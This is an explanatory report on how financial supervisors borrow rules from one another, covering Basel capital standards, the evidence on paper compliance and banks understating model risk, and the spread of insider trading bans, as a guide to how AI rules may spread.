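# How financial supervisors copy each other and what it predicts for AI rules

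## What financial supervisors are and how rules spread between them

Financial supervisors are public authorities that license and inspect banks, insurers or securities firms and can sanction them. Some countries have one supervisor for all three. The United States has many, including the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and an insurance department in every state. Since the 1970s, supervisors have borrowed much from one another, including bank capital rules, bans on insider trading and cyber security guidance, mostly without a treaty requiring it. They now also issue guidance on artificial intelligence (AI), while legislatures write AI laws that cover many sectors. The earlier borrowing offers some evidence on how fast AI rules may spread and whether copied rules will change what firms do.

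### What a supervisor can do to a firm

The closest thing to an international job description for supervisors is *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024), published by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS), a committee of central banks and bank supervisors. It lists 29 principles, the first 13 of which cover supervisors' own powers and functions. *Principle 1* (2024), reproduced in the legal database Better Regulation, requires supervisors to have legal powers to authorise banks, supervise them continuously and make them correct problems in time.

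Before a bank can open, the licensing authority checks its owners, the fitness of its directors and senior managers, its business plan, its internal controls and its projected finances. Better Regulation's *Principle 5* (2024) gives the authority the power to reject an application that falls short. Inspectors keep checking the bank after it opens. If they find an unsafe practice, Better Regulation's *Principle 11* (2024) says the supervisor should act early, with tools that go as far as revoking the licence or recommending that another body revoke it. A supervisor may therefore be able to close a firm, which is one reason firms take its wishes seriously and read even non-binding documents closely.

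Those documents are guidance, and guidance differs from binding rules and statutes in who can issue it and how quickly. Only a legislature can pass a statute. A supervisor can make binding rules, but within powers that a statute gives it and usually after a public consultation. Guidance mostly needs no more than the supervisor's own decision. The OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, went through two of these stages with one text. In September 2018 it joined four other agencies in a statement on what guidance is for. It proposed an amended version as a binding rule in November 2020 and completed the rule early in 2021, almost two and a half years after the statement. (Nothing suggests that anyone was in a hurry, so the gap is an illustration and not an average.)

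Under that rule, the OCC does not take enforcement action against a bank or criticise it merely for departing from guidance. Regulations, by contrast, have the "force and effect of law", a phrase that a notice in the Federal Register (2021), the US government's official gazette, quotes from the Supreme Court. But a supervisor can still act against an unsafe practice whether or not guidance describes it, which blurs the distinction a little.

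### The committees that write soft law

Soft law means agreed standards or guidance that no court enforces as such. Finance has a lot of it, and most comes from a few international standard-setting bodies.

The Basel Committee is the best known. It has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page from KNF, the Polish financial supervisor. One of its first texts addressed the confusion that followed the 1974 failure of the German bank Herstatt by setting out which country's supervisor was responsible for an international bank. The Committee called this 1975 text a "concordat" to signal that it lacked the force of a treaty, according to *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision*.

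That legal position has changed little. Under the BCBS's *Charter*, the Committee decides by consensus and its decisions have no legal force. Members' representatives are typically heads of bank supervision or deputy governors, who can commit their own institutions but cannot legislate for their countries. Members do commit to putting Basel "standards" fully into domestic rules by a deadline and to letting the Committee review the result. The commitment is weaker for "guidelines", which supplement the standards, and weakest for "sound practices", which mainly describe what banks and supervisors already do.

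Countries outside the Committee also widely adopt its standards, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*. This may be partly because the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank also use the Core Principles. BCBS's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) describes these principles as "de facto minimum standards". Formally, a country can decline to have its compliance assessed, according to the IMF's *2024 Revised Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* (2024).

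The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) does similar work for securities regulators. Its members oversee more than 95% of the world's securities markets, in about 130 jurisdictions. The equivalent body for insurance is the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), a voluntary organization whose members come from more than 200 jurisdictions and cover 97% of the world's premiums, according to IAIS's *Members*. In the United States, the states supervise insurers. Their commissioners belong to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes model texts that each state can choose whether to adopt.

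The Financial Stability Board (FSB) works across financial sectors. The G20 governments founded it in April 2009, during the financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks, supervisors and the other standard setters. The FSB's *Annual Financial Report* (2026) lists 70 member institutions, 25 jurisdictions and a secretariat of at most 40 people. Members promise to implement international standards and undergo peer review, but under Article 23 of the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), the charter is not intended to create legal rights or obligations. Agencies wrote all these texts for other agencies, and the texts become law only where a domestic authority makes them law.

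### Four ways a rule can spread

Political scientists call the process diffusion. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2004), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, define it as earlier choices in one country systematically influencing decisions in another. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, stresses that diffusion differs from convergence, which is growing similarity between countries' rules, whatever the cause. Rules can converge without any copying, and countries that copy a text may apply it so differently that they hardly converge.

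Researchers sort the reasons rules spread into coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Finance has examples of each, though some are more convincing than others.

Coercion means that a powerful country or organisation makes a policy a condition of something others want. The IMF is the obvious candidate, because it lends to governments in trouble. Gandrud (2012), in *The diffusion of financial supervisory governance ideas*, tested whether coercion explained how 83 jurisdictions organised supervision. From 1997 many countries moved banking and securities supervision into a single specialised agency, as the United Kingdom had done with its Financial Services Authority (FSA), and the IMF promoted the change. If coercion drove the change, adoptions should follow IMF loans and should be rare among countries that did not borrow. Gandrud found a link with loans among countries whose central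 bank or finance ministry had been in charge, but it disappeared once he allowed for banking crises. Since countries borrow from the IMF largely because they are in crisis, and only nine countries in this group made the change, the data can hardly separate the effect of loans from the effect of crises.

Rules spread through competition when a government changes a rule because it fears losing business to places that have already changed theirs. Gilardi's main example is a study by Beth Simmons and Zachary Elkins of how 182 countries opened or closed their economies to foreign money and trade. Countries tended to move with those that competed for the same capital. A sign of competition is therefore that a country follows its rivals more closely than it follows other countries. The study also found that countries followed others with the same dominant religion, which is hard to explain by competition.

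When rules spread through learning, governments look at results elsewhere. Bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign investors, spread partly in this way: countries were more likely to sign when other countries' treaties seemed to go with more foreign investment. If governments are learning, adoption should speed up after good results and slow down after bad ones. Governments can misread those results. Chile's privatisation of pensions in 1981 impressed its neighbours because savings rose sharply, but the rise later turned out to have mainly other causes.

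Emulation means copying a policy because it has come to look like the proper thing to have. There are strong signs that the FSA model spread this way. Taiwan's unified supervisor gives "Global Trend" as a main reason for its own creation, and a former official of China's central bank told Gandrud that policymakers there had looked to the FSA as the leader of "international fashion". Before 1997 almost no country had a securities supervisor with an English name like the FSA's, but by 2007 about 35% of the sample did. Besides copied names, another sign of emulation is adopting a policy before there is evidence that it works, and the evidence for the FSA model was mixed. One study linked supervisors outside the central bank to fewer bad loans, while another linked separate, unified supervision to banking sectors that were less resilient after a crisis. In June 2010 the British government announced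 that it would abolish the FSA.

In practice, the evidence for norms, learning and competition overlaps. Gilardi points out that researchers have measured all three with much the same number, the average policy or share of adopters among other countries. So a count of adopters doesn't show which of the three led countries to adopt a rule.

### When everyone gets wet at once

A count may not even show that anybody copied. Simmons and colleagues compare an outside shock to a sudden downpour, in which people all put up their umbrellas because of the rain, not because they saw others do it. A banking crash, a large cyber attack or the release of a startling AI product can likewise make supervisors act at the same time without copying each other. Because of this common-shock problem, independent choice is the default explanation unless the evidence favours copying.

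The usual statistical answer is to ask whether a country follows the particular countries it has ties with. In its simplest form the model is

$$y_{i,t} = \rho \sum_j w_{ij}\,y_{j,t-1} + \beta x_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is country $i$'s policy in year $t$, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of its tie to country $j$, $x_{i,t}$ stands for conditions at home and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ for everything else. The sum is a weighted average of what other countries were doing a year earlier, and $\rho$ measures how strongly that average pulls. The ties can be borders, trade, shared committees or anything else that theory suggests. Researchers often add a separate term for each year, to absorb whatever hit all countries in that year. Gilardi warns that this is no cure-all, and it is easy to see why: a crisis that hits closely tied countries harder than others will still look like copying.

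Gandrud tested whether crises push countries towards unified supervision because it solves their problem or because experts are recommending it. If it solves their problem, crises should always have had this effect. If countries are following expert advice, the effect should appear only after experts start recommending it. He found no effect before 1997, when the IMF, the British government and others began to promote the FSA model, and a clear one afterwards. This fits diffusion, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Hardly any country created such an agency before 1997, so an earlier effect would have been hard to detect, and the estimates rest on 16 changes of system. Gandrud also looked at the wave of countries that set up securities regulators on the model of the American SEC in the early 1990s, often with similar names. Neither crises nor the groups of peer countries he tested could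 explain that wave, which is a reason for caution about inferring copying from a cluster of similar reforms.

Tracing how regulators are connected gives better evidence of copying. In *The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks*, Maggetti and Gilardi (2011) mapped the committee of Europe's securities regulators by counting the years in which each pair of agencies sat in the same groups. Across 29 countries, the better connected regulators had adopted more of a voluntary 2003 standard for enforcing financial reporting rules by 2006, and most of the others had caught up by 2010. A common shock does not easily explain why the better connected regulators moved first. National interest might, because countries with large financial industries also tended to be central in the network, especially among newer EU members.

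Reused text is stronger evidence of copying. Gilardi retells the case of Venezuela, which copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so closely that its law referred to the Mexican constitution and listed Venezuela itself. Open citation of a foreign model is nearly as strong. Shared personnel is weaker evidence, because it shows only that rules could have spread that way. The Basel Committee's secretariat, for example, consists mainly of professional staff on temporary loan from member institutions, to which they eventually return.

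### Measuring speed and substance

A simple way to compare how fast rules spread, in cases as different as bank capital and AI guidance, is to measure the time from the first text to adoption by half of those who could adopt. Adoption often follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat as the last candidates adopt. The halfway mark falls in the steep part, so a few late adopters cannot distort it. The measure depends on deciding who could have adopted, and some rules never reach half. SEC-style supervision shows a clear wave on a chart, but it had reached just under 40% of Gandrud's sample by 1996 and flattened out soon afterwards.

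Substance needs a ladder, because a rule can succeed at one level and fail at the next:

1. Formal adoption: the authority has issued or signed the rule.
2. Enforcement: supervisors check for compliance and act when they find none.
3. Changed behaviour: firms do something they would not otherwise have done.
4. Better outcomes: there are fewer failures, frauds or injured customers, or whatever else the rule was for.

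Most diffusion research stops at the bottom step, adoption, because adoption dates are easy to collect. Maggetti and Gilardi treat adoption as only a minimal test of whether a network is effective. A country can adopt a rule without fully putting it into practice. Strong labour rights in a country's trading partners tend to strengthen its own, but Gilardi reports that the effect is larger for laws than for practice. When a country adopts a standard and goes no further, scholars of finance call it "mock" or "cosmetic" compliance; a plainer term is paper compliance.

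### Sectoral rules and general AI laws

Two kinds of rules now apply to AI. Sectoral rules are those a sector's supervisor sets for the firms it oversees. For example, a bank supervisor may tell banks how to check an AI model that decides on loans. General AI laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, cover AI across many sectors.

The sectoral route is faster because the supervisor can issue guidance without a vote in parliament, it already has inspectors inside the firms, and its staff meet their foreign counterparts in Basel several times a year. Its reach is narrow, though. A bank supervisor can tell a bank what to demand of an AI supplier, but it usually has no direct power over a supplier without a financial licence. A general law can bind that supplier, but a legislature has to pass it first, and then somebody has to find or build an authority to enforce it.

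The content of a rule may matter as much as the route by which it spreads. The political scientist Kurt Weyland, whose work Gilardi summarises, separates principles, which set a direction, from models, which specify one design. Countries tend to copy models, such as Chile's pension scheme, with few changes. Principles can also prompt reform in many countries, but those countries carry them out in very different ways. A dozen supervisors could all call for "fair" and "explainable" AI and still have no specific requirements for banks in common.

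The question is whether sectoral rules or general AI laws converge faster, and on what content. The content to watch for is safety substance, meaning the degree to which a rule makes firms test, limit or stop something in a way that a supervisor can check and act on.

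## The Basel bank capital rules

Bank capital rules are the best documented case of supervisors copying one another, and as written they contain substantial safety requirements. A capital requirement is a number, so a supervisor can check whether a bank meets it and act if it doesn't. If copied rules change what firms do in any industry, they should do so in banking.

### How a capital requirement works

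A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have put in plus the profits they have left in the bank. The rest of what the bank lends comes from depositors and other creditors. When loans go bad, the shareholders lose first, so capital protects everyone else up to its full amount. Shareholders tend to choose less capital than the public would like, because deposit insurance and the hope of a bailout shift part of any loss to the public. Capital rules therefore set a minimum.

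Basel I, the Basel Committee's agreement of 1988, put the minimum at 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. At least half of that had to be "core" capital, a stricter category, as Jones and Zeitz (2017) explain in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*. To find its risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies the amount $A_i$ of each type of asset by a risk weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

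$$\text{required capital} = 0.08 \times \sum_i w_i A_i$$

Take a small bank with €300 million of assets:

| Asset | Amount (€m) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount (€m) | Required capital (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Home loans | 100 | 50% | 50 | 4 |
| Company loans | 100 | 100% | 100 | 8 |
| Total | 300 | | 150 | 12 |

The shareholders have to fund €12 million of the €300 million. If the bank sells its bonds and lends the money to companies, the requirement rises to €20 million.

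Basel I had only five risk weights, from 0% to 100%, and loans to companies generally got the highest. A loan to a solid manufacturer required as much capital as a loan to a failing restaurant, but the restaurant paid more interest. Banks therefore had a reason to replace safer loans with riskier ones in the same category. In 1996 the Committee added a capital requirement for market risk, the risk of losses on securities and other instruments that a bank trades, but it did not fix this problem.

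Basel II, agreed in 2004, kept the 8% minimum and changed the risk weights. It has three pillars, covering capital requirements, supervisory oversight and public disclosure. Under the first pillar, a bank can use a standardised approach, in which the weights come from the supervisor or from credit rating agencies. With the supervisor's approval, it can use its own models instead. A bank that does this for loans estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns that estimate into a risk weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted.

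In the German data used in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), the median default probability is 0.38%, which produces a risk weight of 65%. At that weight, the €100 million of company loans in the table would need about €5.2 million of capital instead of €8 million. If the true probability is 0.54%, the weight should be 76% and the capital about €6.1 million. The bank makes this estimate itself, and an error of 0.16 percentage points would lower its required capital by almost €1 million.

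The financial crisis of 2008 discredited parts of Basel II. Between 2010 and 2014 the Committee agreed Basel III, which raised the amount and quality of capital. It also added a leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, and a requirement to hold enough liquid assets to survive a run. A final package in 2017 limited how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. An "input floor" sets a minimum for the default probabilities in those models, and an "output floor" sets a minimum for the total requirement, relative to the standardised approach. Members have had the most trouble with this package.

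### How far the rules spread

Only the Committee's members promised to apply the Basel rules. Yet by the late 1990s, roughly ten years after the first text, more than 100 countries outside the Committee had based their bank rules on Basel I, according to *Financial convergence in the financial periphery* (Jones and Zeitz, 2019). That is about half the countries in the world. The IMF and the World Bank encouraged these countries to adopt Basel I, and it was simple enough for a modest supervisory agency to run.

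Basel II had neither advantage. Nobody campaigned for it in the same way outside the Committee, and it was designed for large international banks. It still spread, but most adopters took only parts of it. Jones and Zeitz divided it into ten components and counted how many each of 100 jurisdictions outside the Committee had adopted, mostly using surveys by the Financial Stability Institute, which trains supervisors. By 2015, 71 had adopted at least one component, but the mean was only 3.52. Eighteen had adopted one or two, and 15 had adopted eight or more. The few that reported adopting all ten included Norway, Taiwan, Serbia and Bolivia.

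The time to the halfway mark therefore depends on what counts as adoption. Basel II passed the mark within eleven years if one component is enough, but if a country needs eight, it had reached 15% by 2015 and uptake had already levelled off. This survey could therefore be cited to describe Basel II as either a global standard or a rich countries' club. Basel III was at an earlier stage, with 41 of the 100 countries having adopted at least one of its eight components and a mean of 1.34.

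Regulators mostly adopted the simple parts of the Basel rules. Jones and Zeitz found in their 2017 paper that only 19 of the jurisdictions let banks use internal models for any kind of risk, and that the number had not grown since 2010. The figures probably overstate adoption a little, because answering the survey was voluntary and regulators with something to report had more reason to reply. Spot checks against national laws suggested that the answers were generally accurate.

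### Who followed whom

In their 2019 paper, Jones and Zeitz looked for copying by asking whether countries outside the Committee followed the particular countries they had financial ties with. In 2008, for example, Colombia and Madagascar each had six foreign-owned banks. Colombia's came from Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had all made considerable progress with the Basel rules. Madagascar's came from France, Mauritius and Mali, and the last two had adopted much less. Colombia had adopted six components of Basel II, while Madagascar had adopted one.

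To test this more generally, they used spatial lags, which are weighted averages of other countries' earlier choices. The lag is the term that $\rho$ multiplies in the diffusion model above. In 2008, Nigerian banks had subsidiaries in Cameroon, Rwanda, Uganda, Ghana and the United Kingdom, so Nigeria's lag for "banks operating abroad" is the average number of components that those five countries had adopted a year before. Because the lag is an average, a country tied to five others with two components each gets a lag of two, while a country tied to one with ten components gets a lag of ten. A sum would give both countries ten, because it also reflects how many ties a country has.

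Jones and Zeitz calculated such lags for four financial ties:

- foreign banks operating in the country;
- the country's own banks operating abroad;
- shared membership of a network of bank supervisors (they coded twelve networks, most of them regional);
- competition for capital, which they assumed between countries with the same credit rating.

A fifth lag, for trading partners, served as a placebo. If trading partners seemed to matter as much as banking ties, the model would probably be picking up general openness to the world economy. The model also controlled for region, corruption, recent IMF agreements and the size of the financial sector, among other things.

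The main results cover 96 countries in 2008, with all five lags in the model at once. A country had adopted 0.572 more components for each additional component that the countries hosting its banks had adopted on average. One more component among fellow members of supervisors' networks was associated with 1.085 more. Trade and the other two financial ties had no clear effect in this model.

The network effect is less dominant than it looks, because network averages vary less from country to country than host-country averages do. A typical difference (one standard deviation) in the network average went with about 0.9 of a component, compared with about 0.7 for the host-country average. Conditions at home mattered about as much, with typical differences in corruption, in the depth of the financial sector and in how far a few banks dominate the market each going with 0.6 to 1.0 of a component.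 The network coefficient is above one, which taken literally means that countries slightly more than match any increase among their peers. It seems more likely that the network term also captures other things that members have in common, although the controls for region should have removed some of them.

In 2013, competition for capital was the only statistically significant tie. An increase of three components among countries with the same credit rating was associated with 0.834 more at home. Supervisors' networks and banks abroad were no longer significant. The sample had also changed, because the Basel Committee expanded in 2009 and the 65 countries still outside it no longer included Brazil, China or South Korea. Jones and Zeitz think the smaller economies left in the sample have less at stake abroad and more at stake in attracting investors. That is plausible, but having a third fewer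 countries in the sample also makes any effect harder to detect.

They also ran models that treat countries' choices as simultaneous. The effect of networks was significant in all of them, but the effect of banks abroad disappeared. The trade placebo became significant when they included the Committee's own members, who had all committed to Basel II and trade a lot with each other. Shared networks have the best support of the four ties, but the exact numbers are not reliable.

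Even the best of these results show only how much of Basel II a country had adopted by a given date. Jones and Zeitz did not study when countries adopted it, because their theory does not predict timing, and they did not measure enforcement. Their results suggest that ties between supervisors help rules spread, but cannot show how much those ties speed up adoption.

*Why do countries implement Basel II?* (Cho 2013), a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, covers more countries and reaches a partly similar conclusion. It uses data on 150 countries and case studies of Chile, Hong Kong, South Korea and Malaysia. Implementation was very uneven and came in clusters, and countries' decisions depended heavily on those of the countries they were closely connected with. Cho also found that diffusion reinforced partial, gradual and delayed implementation. This makes sense if regulators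 look to their peers for what is normal, since a regulator whose peers have adopted three components and postponed the rest can do the same without embarrassment.

### Why poorer countries adopt rules that fit them badly

Basel II depends on things that many countries lack, including credit rating agencies, highly skilled supervisors and good information about borrowers. Under the standardised approach, a loan to an unrated company gets the same 100% risk weight as it did under Basel I. Even in Germany, only 0.1% of the companies in Behn and colleagues' sample had an external rating. A poor country that adopts the standardised approach may therefore do a lot of work and end up with roughly the same capital requirements as before, at least for company loans.

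The Basel standards appeal to countries mostly because foreign regulators and investors use them to judge banks. Under American law, the Federal Reserve may license a foreign bank only if the authorities in its home country supervise the whole group comprehensively. Jones and Zeitz report that in the 2000s, American and European regulators commonly used the Basel standards as their reference point for judging this supervision. Investors and rating agencies used the standards in a similar way. The rating agency Fitch complained that Colombia's banks trailed their international peers because the country had not fully aligned itself with Basel III. An executive director of India's central bank said that the mere "perception" of a lower standard would put Indian banks at a disadvantage. A leading banker in Ghana worried about being "left behind" in the competition for capital as Nigeria and other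 African markets changed their laws.

Supervisors have their own reasons to adopt the Basel rules. Vietnamese regulators wanted a "common language" with the home supervisors of the foreign banks they were letting in. If there is a crisis, a regulator who followed international best practice is also harder to blame than one who designed rules better suited to local banks. Pressure from the IMF explains less than one might expect. It seems to have helped Basel I spread, but the IMF gave inconsistent advice on Basel II. Belize reported in 2015 that it was not implementing Basel II because the IMF had advised against it, while the IMF pushed for adoption in French-speaking West Africa.

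Large international banks also save money when the same rules apply everywhere. Nigerian banks have argued for stricter rules, and eventually Basel II and III, in the West African countries where they operate. Small and weakly capitalised banks typically lose from adoption. Jones and Zeitz expected more adoption where a few big international banks dominate, and found some support for this in their 2017 regressions.

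Almost none of these benefits depends on whether the rule suits the country's banks. International officials now often advise poorer countries to adopt Basel selectively, but Jones and Zeitz object that this advice ignores the pressure to look fully compliant. They have a point, though their own figures are more reassuring, since most countries did adopt selectively and those with deeper financial sectors adopted more. Suitability seems to influence what countries adopt, even if reputation often matters more.

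### Compliance on paper

A country that adopts a rule mainly to help its reputation can avoid much of the work of complying by enforcing the rule loosely. The political scientists Hyoung-Kyu Chey and Andrew Walter studied this in East Asia. Chey concluded that Taiwan and South Korea adopted Basel I because their authorities feared that foreign markets would close to banks that did not comply. Chey described Japan's compliance between 1998 and 2003 as "cosmetic". According to Jones and Zeitz, both scholars showed that laws and guidelines can match the international standard while banks and supervisors carry on much as before.

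A supervisor can make a bank look better capitalised than it is by letting it keep bad loans on its books at full value. Suppose that the bank in the table has €12 million of capital, and that companies will never repay €5 million of its loans. If the bank writes off those loans, its capital falls to €7 million and its risk-weighted assets to €145 million, which gives a ratio of 4.8%. If the supervisor doesn't make it write them off, the ratio stays at 8%, and the statute, the formula and the published ratio all look right. A foreign investor can read the statute quickly, but would need the loan files to find the €5 million loss.

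Rich countries do this too. Japan was a founding member of the Basel Committee, and scholars have documented similar behaviour among other members. If Bolivia reports ten components and another country reports four, the survey doesn't show which country's banks would better survive a bad year.

### Whether the rules made banks safer

One group of studies skips the question of enforcement and looks directly at outcomes. Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache (2011), in *Basel Core Principles and bank soundness*, compared how well countries complied with the Core Principles, the Committee's standards for how supervisors should work, with how risky their banks were. They had data on more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. Their measure of risk was the Z-score, usually defined as

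$$Z = \frac{\text{return on assets} + \text{capital}/\text{assets}}{\text{standard deviation of return on assets}}$$

A bank's Z-score is the number of standard deviations its return on assets would have to fall to wipe out its capital, so a higher score means a safer bank. A bank with a 1% return on assets, capital worth 8% of its assets and a standard deviation of returns of 1.5 percentage points has a Z-score of 6.

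Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache found no robust link between Z-scores and compliance, whether they used the overall compliance index or any of its components. They also found no link when they calculated a Z-score for each country's whole banking system.

*Banking on the Principles* (Demirguc-Kunt, Detragiache and Tressel, 2008), an earlier study, was a little more encouraging. It found that banks had better financial strength ratings from Moody's in countries that complied better with the principles on providing information. Compliance with the other principles made no robust difference. The result held when the researchers allowed for the quality of a country's institutions and for the possibility that stronger banks lead to better compliance. But ratings are analysts' opinions, and analysts who depend on published information may give better ratings in countries that publish more of it.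 The later study found no robust link for any component, which makes the earlier result look fragile.

Defenders of the Core Principles have some good replies. Countries with weak banks have the most reason to improve their supervision, which could hide a real benefit when countries are compared. Z-scores rest on reported profits, which can look steady until the year a bank fails. The Principles mostly describe how a supervisor should work, so the study does not test the 8% ratio. The compliance index may also mix real supervision with compliance on paper. That may well be true, but it's an awkward defence, because it implies that a good compliance grade is weak evidence that a country supervises its banks well.

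The German study by Behn and colleagues has a much stronger design. Germany introduced Basel II in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 large banks, which accounted for about half of all lending, chose to use their own models for loans. The supervisor approved the models portfolio by portfolio over a period of up to five years, so for a while each bank had some loans under its own models and others still waiting to switch. A lower estimate of default risk reduced the capital the bank had to hold for loans that had switched. The bank also reported estimates for the loans still waiting, but these did not affect its capital requirement.

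This let the researchers compare two banks that lent to the same company in the same year, one under each regime. The default probability concerns the company, not the terms of the loan, so the two estimates should be about the same, but those that counted towards capital were 22 to 29% lower than those that didn't. Correcting an error of that size at the median would raise the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

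Loans under the banks' own models were actually no safer than the loans still waiting to move to those models. Between 2.1 and 3.0% of them defaulted each year from 2008 to 2012, against 1.9 to 2.6% of the loans still waiting. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans under their models, which suggests they knew about the risk. They understated risk most for the borrowers they rated safest, where the formula is steepest and a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, while the actual default rate was 0.53%. Banks that were short of capital also reported lower risk than better capitalised banks for the same company in the same year. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an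 increase of 76%.

The supervisors missed this because banks generally did not lower the estimates for existing loans when a portfolio switched, a change somebody would have noticed. The problem was worse among loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues suspect that the rules changed how banks used the softer information in their models, such as judgements about a company's managers, but they do not accuse the banks of fraud.

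The winner's curse is a more innocent explanation. When several banks assess a company, each with some error, the bank with the most optimistic estimate offers the best terms and wins the business. The loans on banks' books would then have risk estimates that are too low, even if nobody intended it. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but think the higher interest rates suggest that banks knew their estimates were too low. This evidence is weaker than the rest because they could work out interest rates for only a small part of the sample. The gap between risk weights and actual losses was larger under the advanced approach, where banks had more freedom, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that rigid rules stopped banks from correcting their models.

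The study covers one country, five years and company loans of at least €1.5 million. It doesn't show that Basel II was worse than Basel I overall. Defenders can point out that the approved models predicted company defaults better than the others, and that the banks using them shifted lending towards borrowers they rated as safe, as the Committee had hoped. Those banks' lending also grew by about 9% relative to other banks, which may have done some good, though Behn and colleagues don't estimate how much.

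The Committee responded mainly by changing the rules. The floors in its 2017 package limit how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by reporting low risk. That year the European Central Bank also began a review of banks' models, with more than 200 on-site inspections and about 100 staff. Behn and colleagues welcome the floors but doubt that more inspectors, or models written by supervisors, would solve the problem. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

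German banks did more than comply on paper. Inspectors examined every model, and the banks built expensive systems because the rule required them. Basel II in Germany reached the stage of changed behaviour on the ladder from adoption to outcomes, but some of the change was in the wrong direction.

### Where copying stalled

The Committee's own members have been slow to implement parts of Basel III. Mitchell (2021), in *The Power of Delay*, tracked when member states implemented its components between 2011 and 2019. Mitchell found that countries where companies get most of their money from banks, rather than from stock and bond markets, were quicker to implement the parts that favoured their banks and slower with the parts that did not. The proposed reason is that a government whose economy depends on bank loans has to look after its banks, whether or not they lobby.

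The longest delay, however, is in the United States, the standard example of an economy that relies on markets. Nine years after the 2017 package, it still has no final rule. A 2023 proposal would have raised capital requirements for affected bank holding companies by an estimated 16%. A revised 2024 plan cut the increase to 9% for the largest, globally important banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies started again with proposals that rescinded the 2023 plan, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026).

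The Chinese financial news site 中财网 reports in *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026) that the new version would lower capital requirements by about 5%. These percentages cover different groups of banks, so their direction is more informative than their size. On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected to finish the rules shortly. 中财网 reports that the plan is to finish them by the end of the year. The proposal did not say when banks would have to comply. Bautzer and Wilkes note in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) that without a deadline, risk teams at banks struggle to get the money to prepare.

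Other members have been watching, and much of the hesitation concerns the new market risk rules, known as the FRTB (Fundamental Review of the Trading Book), especially the conditions under which banks may use their own models. In April, David Bailey of the Bank of England said he expected a global consensus on such models, and the United Kingdom was reviewing the American and European proposals before completing its own rules (Devasabai 2026, *BoE's Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models*). In May, the European Commission was planning permanent changes to its version to keep a level playing field with the United States (Wilkes 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*).

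By September the British regulator was struggling to follow the American rules. Many small differences in those rules together give banks a stronger incentive to use their own models, as Wilkes (2026) explains in *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves*. According to Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already have to apply the FRTB and chose its standardised approach, think their regulators could still follow the softer American rules.

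Supervisors are still influencing one another, but now toward looser rules. The motive looks more like competition than learning, since the Commission's stated concern is a level playing field and nobody has results from the American version yet. The looser rules may also change little in practice. Wilkes (2026) reports in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* that risk managers expect the American-inspired reform to increase banks' use of their own models only slightly, and only on some trading desks.

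## Securities regulators: insider trading bans and the agreement to share evidence

The Basel II surveys counted adoptions but not enforcement. For insider trading bans, researchers have dated both the law and the first prosecution in each country, so they can test what a copied law does before anyone enforces it. Securities regulators also used IOSCO to spread an agreement to collect evidence for one another. This agreement seems to have achieved more than many of the bans.

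### What an insider trading ban is for

Insider trading means buying or selling shares using important information that the public does not have. For example, a finance director who knows that profits have collapsed might sell shares to a buyer who does not know. Buyers cannot tell which sellers are insiders, so they offer a little less for all shares. Companies then raise less money when they issue new shares. In other words, shareholders require a higher return, which is called the cost of equity. A ban that works should lower it.

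The United States was the first country to ban insider trading, in a 1934 statute, and the first to prosecute anyone for it, in 1961. The American rule is a general prohibition of fraud that the courts have developed over time, and it does not contain the words "insider trading". Pakistan's 1995 text is much clearer, but the country had not enforced it by the end of 1998. The text forbids anyone who has been associated with a listed company in the previous six months from trading on unpublished information that could move the share price.

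### Many laws, few prosecutions

Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, studied all 103 countries that had stock markets. Before 1990, 34 of them had a law against insider trading and 9 had prosecuted somebody. By the end of 1998 the numbers were 87 and 38. Most of the countries that had a law but no prosecution were emerging markets:

| | Countries | With a law | With a prosecution |
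|---|---|---|---|
| Developed markets | 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Emerging markets | 81 | 65 | 20 |

Insider trading bans spread very slowly at first, then quickly. *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2009) lists the dates for 55 of the countries. Canada was the second of these to adopt a ban, in 1966, 32 years after the United States. Half of the 55 had bans by 1990, and half of the full set of 103 countries had them by 1993 at the latest. Reaching the halfway mark took more than half a century, compared with eleven years for Basel II by the loosest measure.

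Part of the rush probably came from a common shock, as Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Russia were all building stock markets after communism and needed securities laws of every kind. But the World Bank, the IMF, IOSCO and others were also asking or advising their members to adopt such laws, an approach that Bhattacharya and Daouk call "cut and paste".

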